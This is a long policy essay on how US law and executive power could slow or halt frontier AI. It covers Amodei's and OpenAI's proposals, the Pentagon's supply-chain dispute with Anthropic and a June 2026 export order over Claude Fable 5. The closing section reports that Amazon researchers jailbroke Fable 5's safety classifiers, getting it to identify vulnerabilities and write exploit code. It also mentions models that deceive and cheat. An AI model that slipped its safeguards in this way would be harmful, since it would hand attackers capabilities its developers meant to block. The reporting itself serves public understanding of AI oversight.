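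Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, models could act, deceive and cheat, so researchers had something to study and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

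His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on the speed at which AI improves itself would be harder still.

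The plan would use embedded evaluators to let a government see what happens before release. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. Evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and examine both how it trains models and the finished product. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the idea immediately, and OpenAI said it would follow.

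The American Conservative questioned the evaluators' independence. It reported that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. It also reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The Accenture contract is more worrying, because a firm paid that much has an obvious reason not to upset its client, whereas METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A government that licensed evaluators could withdraw the licence of one that was too lenient, and it could also choose or pay evaluators itself.

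Evaluators' access has also been a problem. Thezvi wrote that the laboratories had given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Bank supervisors do not depend on a bank's goodwill for access, which is an argument for guaranteeing evaluators' access by law.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined federal legislation that would allow AI development to be halted. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block both training and deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The Business Times described this as a power to temporarily halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily.

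Under this outline, Congress could slow frontier AI development in two ways. It could cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models beyond a certain capability until they have adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and would let an agency set the thresholds. A cap on computing power is simpler to measure, but a company with better algorithms can build a more capable model within the same cap. Capability thresholds address the danger more directly, though someone has to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

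He still rejects a general pause, for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. The first reason would not apply if every country stopped, and Thezvi wanted him to say whether he would favour stopping in that case. Thezvi also saw no explanation of why he was confident about safety. Other critics find his position contradictory. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried, but argued that when a worried company keeps building AI, it makes doing so acceptable for everyone else.

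### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

The most novel part of the November outline is a waiting period. A developer that finished a model much more capable than its predecessors could not use that model to improve later frontier models for 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the period considerably. Narrow exceptions would allow work on safety and compliance.

The rule is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei compared the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he does not think AI can yet build its successors without people, but he expects it could soon.

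The wait is less open than testing to the charge of self-protection. Its main burden is lost time, which grows with the amount of AI research a company does, so it falls most heavily on the frontier developers and barely affects start-ups. It also does not obviously favour the leader over a close rival, because both must wait after each big advance.

The waiting period has practical weaknesses. A developer could divide one large improvement into several that are each too small to trigger the wait. Staff would also have to separate safety work from capability work, although a model that finds errors in training software does both. Gould and Bostock's forecast suggested that even a wait that everyone observed would slow research only somewhat.

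Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants from Congress. Critics can fairly cite the gap as a sign of how much he is willing to give up. The gap is also consistent with his argument that there is a limit to what a company can do alone, since it loses part of its lead each day it waits and its competitors do not.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

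Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Altman admitted that the position did not come naturally to him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

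The limits would be a series of thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still follow what the model was doing (monitorability). The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

To place a model on this scale, OpenAI would combine other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the n tokens that actually followed, then:

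perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it chose at random among eight tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The measure is precise, but it would be hard to base a law on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much more capable in use. Diario TI reported that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's numbers because they come from its internal code. Amodei nonetheless welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure.

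The two proposals differ most over who decides. Amodei wants Congress to create the rules and an agency to apply them. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on shared standards, and they gave governments no specific role. They did not say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They explained that voluntary restraint is difficult because OpenAI makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals are being as careful. That uncertainty is as good a reason for a law as for shared standards. Without a law, OpenAI's plan also faces the antitrust problem, because competitors would be agreeing among themselves on when their products may improve.

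### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Both sides want American companies to stay ahead of China and accept that badly designed rules can do harm. Much of their disagreement comes from different expectations about the technology and government.

The biggest disagreement is over how soon AI will improve itself with little human help. According to Albergotti, Sacks in 2025 expected gradual progress in a competitive market, with people still supervising most tasks. Albergotti found some support for this view in Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can master difficult problems and still fail at simple ones. Clark thought it was too early to conclude that progress would be gradual, because systems that learn to improve themselves could suddenly speed up. The Straits Times reported that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.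 This finding supports Clark's view, but it does not show that the process will continue without people, which the waiting period is meant to prevent.

They also differ on what companies would gain from extra time. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during its delay, and OpenAI found previously unknown escape routes during its own pause in September. These results are evidence that slowing down can help with computer security. They are much weaker evidence that it would help with alignment, where researchers may not know what to fix.

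The harm from slowing down depends on the size of the American lead over China. If China did not slow down at all, the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock forecast for a 60-day wait could erase more than half of the lead that ChinaTalk estimates. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers would have less American work to learn from. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls to hold Chinese developers back, and supports an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

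China might use an American slowdown to catch up. The New Indian Express described a model of a two-player race by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. If this is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could matter more than export controls. The model assumes that each player acts as one, but neither country's AI industry does.

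Verification is another point of dispute. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground tests, which countries could not detect from a distance. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its machines are training a new model or answering users' questions. This is a serious objection to an agreement with China to limit the speed of AI development. It matters less inside the United States, where a law could place evaluators inside data centres.

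The remaining disagreement is over how officials would use a power to halt AI development. Opponents expect the government to use it clumsily, for the benefit of large companies, or for political ends, while Amodei believes a statute can restrict officials to acting on four defined risks. Congress has not passed such a statute, so the nearest evidence is how officials have used the powers they already have.

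## Federal powers to compel, exclude, investigate or speed up a developer

No statute covers halting AI development, so the executive has to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as wartime production, sanctions, consumer protection, government purchasing and export control. The Commerce Department used export control against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The president also controls land, permits and money that can speed a developer up, and a government that has helped a company build its data centres may be less willing to stop the work done in them.

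### Orders, allocation and information under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War and has to renew most of it periodically. Title I lets the president make a company accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and fill it before its other orders. The Act counts homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as national defence, so this condition is easy to meet. Presidents have delegated the power to federal departments, and the Pentagon uses it routinely to buy equipment. A supplier must accept or reject an order within days. Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

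Priority orders compel work, so they are poorly suited to stopping it, but they could slow a developer indirectly. If the Pentagon ordered a very large amount of model use from OpenAI, the company might have to serve those requests with chips it had reserved for its next training run. OpenAI would probably sue, arguing that the order was a pretext and that the Pentagon did not need the work.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. He could use this to direct computing power away from a developer, which comes closer to halting it. *AI 2027* imagines the allocation power being used to help the leading developer instead. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that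 market. Advanced chips might qualify. Governments have seldom used the allocation power, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce masks and surgical gloves in the country.

Moving a data centre's capacity from one company to another would be a much bigger step than holding back a shipment of masks. The company that lost it could demand compensation and argue that Congress never clearly authorised such a transfer. In a similar case in 1952, when the DPA was already in force, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power.

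Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government compel reports, records and testimony. President Joe Biden relied on the DPA in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At the time, no developer was known to have used that much. The companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found, and owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their location and capacity. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter.

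Critics objected that a law about defence production did not cover reports on commercial software. No court decided the point, because Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finalised its rule. While it lasted, the order gave officials information about a model before its release, which few American measures have done since, but it gave them no power to act on what they learned. A scheme that depends on an executive order has little protection, since the next president can quickly cancel it.

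Section 708 of the Act bears on the antitrust dispute between the companies and the FTC's chairman. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision to meet a threat to national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, that no agreement less harmful to competition would do. The government used the section during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The law is about producing more, so it is an odd fit for a joint slowdown, but a president could try to use it for one without waiting for Congress. The president could also refuse to approve such an agreement.

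### Emergency economic powers and the exemption for information

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then, the same day, block transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in some respects this power reaches further than export control. For example, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, and a frontier model that customers use over the internet is arguably a cloud-based service too.

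The Berman Amendment stops the president from using the Act to control "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A company that lost access to Fable in June 2026 argued in a lawsuit that the model and its answers are also informational materials. The argument is plausible for a chatbot that writes essays but weaker for an agent that breaks into a server, because the agent's customer is buying an action more than information.

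Trump could also have relied on the national emergency declared in Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. Harvard Law Review argues that the order is a poor basis for restricting an American model, because its purpose was to keep dangerous foreign technology out of the country. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the letter the Commerce Department can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company.

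These limits make the Act hard to use in the early stages of a model's development. When an American company trains a model in an American data centre, there is no obvious foreign transaction for the president to block. A foreign investor's or employee's involvement might qualify, but a court would ask how blocking that person's interest addressed a threat from abroad. The power is most useful for blocking a model's release to foreign customers.

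### What a Federal Trade Commission investigation can do

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission can open an investigation on suspicion alone and demand documents and testimony. The commission was investigating OpenAI by July 2023, studied partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in 2024, and in September 2025 ordered several companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation.

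A Federal Trade Commission investigation does not itself stop a developer's work. The commission needs a settlement or an order to do that, and either can take years. In its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, the commission made the company delete the facial-recognition models it had built with users' photographs. A frontier developer could likewise have to delete a model if the commission showed that the company had obtained its training data by deceiving people.

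In a case about dangerous capabilities, the hard part would be proving a violation. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, and a model that only its developer uses has no consumers. A deception claim would be stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made public promises about delays, monitoring and safeguards, and a company that broke such a promise while customers relied on it would be open to such a claim. This gives the commission some power to enforce voluntary commitments, but a company can avoid the risk by promising less.

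The president also influences the commission. Congress designed it to be independent, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 then told the commission to review investigations begun under Biden to ensure that they did not unduly burden AI innovation. Political direction can also work against a company, though the courts offer some protection. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the commission's demand to Media Matters, a liberal press-monitoring group, ruling that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

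### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's power as a customer has been tested hardest. In 2026 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tried to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes.

Relations between the government and Anthropic had been good until then. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence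 and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It did not think Claude could reliably conduct such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and it argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

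Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February. If it still refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the government. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

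Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The restrictions on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. An order for the same model without those clauses would therefore have required no new training. However, the DPA regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic had always sold Claude to the Pentagon with the two prohibitions. An order to retrain a model so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because it would have required the company to make a product it did not sell.

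Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

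Hegseth's ban, which started as a social media post, could have stopped Anthropic from training models if taken literally. No other measure in the dispute came so close to halting a frontier developer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. If the ban had forced Amazon to choose between the two customers, Anthropic could have lost many of the machines on which it builds and runs Claude.

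The law did not go nearly that far. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive defence computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of a 2018 supply-chain law. A company excluded under this section has 60 days to challenge the decision, and must do so in the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in California.

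In the California case, the Justice Department read the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to the law firm Wiley's note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government told the court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for their other work. It said they could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

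#### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

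Lin based much of her reasoning on the sequence of events. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael complained in it that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation became final, he emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model. Lin could not see why they would do so if they feared the company might sabotage its software.

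The Pentagon's technical argument also changed during the case. Michael at first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation. The company showed that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then said its real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. This worry is more serious, because tests can miss hidden behaviour in a large model. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the Justice Department called such models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier on this point than any other company's model, so its argument rested only on its distrust of Anthropic.

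The case against Lin's ruling does not depend on sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but it does not obviously justify ordering the Treasury and the State Department to drop the company too.

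The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the 2018 law. On 8 April it had refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation.

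Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law also covers a supplier who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took this phrase to mean arrange, operate or control the product. On that reading, the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" and said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252.

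Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection reflects the main difficulty with the majority's reading, which is that every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. Anthropic made the same point on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, saying the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

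The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy it.

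#### How much pressure the exclusion put on Anthropic

Because of the dispute, more than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of working with it, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction prevented much of that loss, so the case does not show what a president could have done without court intervention.

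Even so, the exclusion did not stop any training run, internal use of a model or public release. Anthropic announced Mythos a month after the designation, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic kept both restrictions. A government that needs a company's product has trouble sustaining a boycott, and by June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

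Federal agencies can act quickly when a president opposes a company. Several stopped using Claude within hours of Trump's post, without any finding of their own that it was dangerous. But government pressure does not necessarily make a developer more cautious. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, and its success in Washington gives other companies a commercial reason not to insist on limits of their own.

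### Land, permits and contracts

The federal government can help frontier developers get the enormous amounts of electricity and computing power they need. In January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land for AI data centres, with conditions on security and clean power. Trump replaced that order in July 2025, directing agencies to offer federal sites and speed up environmental reviews for large data centres, including those needing more than 100 megawatts. The Energy Department chose four sites, among them the Oak Ridge reservation in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

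As a landlord, the Energy Department could write a lease that requires a developer on its land to admit inspectors or to stop a training run after a serious incident. Because the developer would have agreed to these terms in advance, they would be much easier to defend in court than an order under the DPA. But the government has to ask for them before construction, when it is competing to attract the investment. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on a site, the government would also lose rent, local jobs and the success of its own programme by closing it. Permits have a similar weakness, because an agency can delay one before the data centre is built but has much less influence over what the owner later does inside.

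Stargate is the most prominent project with presidential backing. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. The money was private, and Trump contributed mostly his endorsement and a promise to use emergency powers to help with electricity supply, so the project gives the government few contractual rights over OpenAI. But it gives Trump a political stake, because a halt at OpenAI would embarrass him as well as the company.

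His support had limits. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. He said America had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, advisers treat OpenBrain as irreplaceable.

Government contracts followed the same pattern. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. With four suppliers, Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had alternatives. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. But each time the government drops a company, it relies more on those that remain.

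### Government shareholdings

In June 2026 senior officials discussed acquiring shares in the biggest AI companies, according to reports summarised by Transformer. Sam Altman had reportedly suggested to Trump that OpenAI could voluntarily give the government some of its shares. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take half the stock of major AI companies as a tax and put it in a national wealth fund. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, replied that the public already owned about 26% of the company through the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. His claim drew a lot of criticism.

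How much control a government gets from owning shares depends on the rights attached to them. The Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, without a seat on the board, and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel two months earlier, the administration took a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants.

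A stake like the one in Intel would give the government a financial reason to protect an AI developer but almost no means of restraining it. If a pause lowered the share price, the Treasury would lose money along with the other shareholders. The conflict of interest would be worse if the government owned part of only one developer, because it would also be regulating that company's competitors. Altman's reported offer of shares therefore deserves some suspicion, whatever his motives, because it could win OpenAI the government's favor.

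If the terms of a golden share in a frontier developer covered large training runs and the internal use of new models, the president could stop either without a new statute or a finding of danger. This would be the most direct federal power over AI development and the easiest to abuse, because the president could use it for any reason the terms allowed. A president committed to the company's success might never use it.

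### The powers compared

The speeds and legal challenges below are estimates where no government has yet used the power against a frontier developer.

| Power | Statute and trigger | What the government can order | Speed | Likely legal challenge | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | 50 U.S.C. § 4511; a need for national defence | Accept government work and do it first | Days | The order is a pretext, or ignores the supplier's normal terms | Training and internal deployment, indirectly, by occupying chips |
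| DPA allocation | 50 U.S.C. § 4511; extra findings for civilian markets | Redirect chips or data-centre capacity | Days or weeks | No clear authority from Congress; compensation | Training and internal deployment |
| DPA information demands | 50 U.S.C. § 4555; administering the Act | Reports, records and testimony | Weeks or months | Commercial AI falls outside a production law | Information about all three stages, but no power to stop them |
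| Emergency economic powers | 50 U.S.C. §§ 1701–1702; a declared emergency over a foreign threat | Block dealings that involve foreigners | Same day | The exemption for informational materials | Mainly release to foreign customers |
| FTC investigation | 15 U.S.C. § 45; suspected unfair or deceptive practices | Documents at first; later, changed practices or deleted models | Months or years | No substantial injury; retaliation | Mainly release; trained models through deletion |
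| Supply-chain exclusion | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713; a risk to government systems | Remove the supplier from defence systems and contractors' defence work | Days | Retaliation; no fair hearing; no real supply-chain risk | None directly |
| Federal land and permits | Land and environmental laws; the developer applies | Conditions on the site or its use | Months or years | Conditions unrelated to the lease or permit | Future training capacity; more if the lease covers it |
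| Contracts | Procurement laws; the government wants the product | Security and terms of use | Weeks or months | Breach of contract; retaliation | Usually only the government's own use |
| Shareholding | No AI-specific statute; a negotiated deal | Whatever the shares' terms allow | Months | No authority to acquire the shares | All three with a suitable veto; otherwise none |

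## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The federal government has forced a leading AI model off the market once, using export-control law. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The controls lasted 18 days.

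### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find software flaws before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation, blocked requests that looked like hacking and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

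At the time of the order, Fable 5 had the highest capability score of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. It was not necessarily the best model at every task.

Before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had also approved the release. If so, one part of the administration stopped the product three days after another part had cleared it.

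In between, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to give answers its safeguards are meant to block. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which made the warning hard for Anthropic to dismiss.

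David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement of 12 June.

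The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence for sending or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

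Lutnick seems to have known that the order would force Anthropic to take the model offline. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post reproduced in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei told him, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The exchange has not appeared in any official document. If it is accurate, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the product from Americans as well.

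### The government's account and Anthropic's

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon's researchers had found and whether it justified withdrawing the model.

| Point in dispute | Administration officials and Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak produced | Something close to a working cyber weapon, according to Sacks | Routine defensive work that revealed none of Mythos's special abilities |
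| Whether Fable 5 was unusual | The government had made its own assessment of the risk of spreading the model | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration |
| What happened before the letter | Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, and government systems needed time to strengthen their defences | It misunderstood a minor finding |

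Anthropic's evidence is more detailed. The company named the models it compared with Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so other researchers with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The government has not published its own assessment.

A jailbreak that produces harmless work can still be a warning, because the same technique might work on a harmful request. Anthropic therefore distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one unlocks only material that the classifiers block as a precaution, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but conceded that somebody probably would, since no developer can make a model completely resistant.

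That concession makes Anthropic's strongest objection to the order quite persuasive. The company argued that a rule under which any jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked for the controls to be lifted, and for a new process for judging the risks of AI, in an open letter two days after the order.

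In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order was not "based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that his department had evaluated the risk and that its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes such assessments. But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model this good at hacking, but outsiders cannot check this without CAISI's results.

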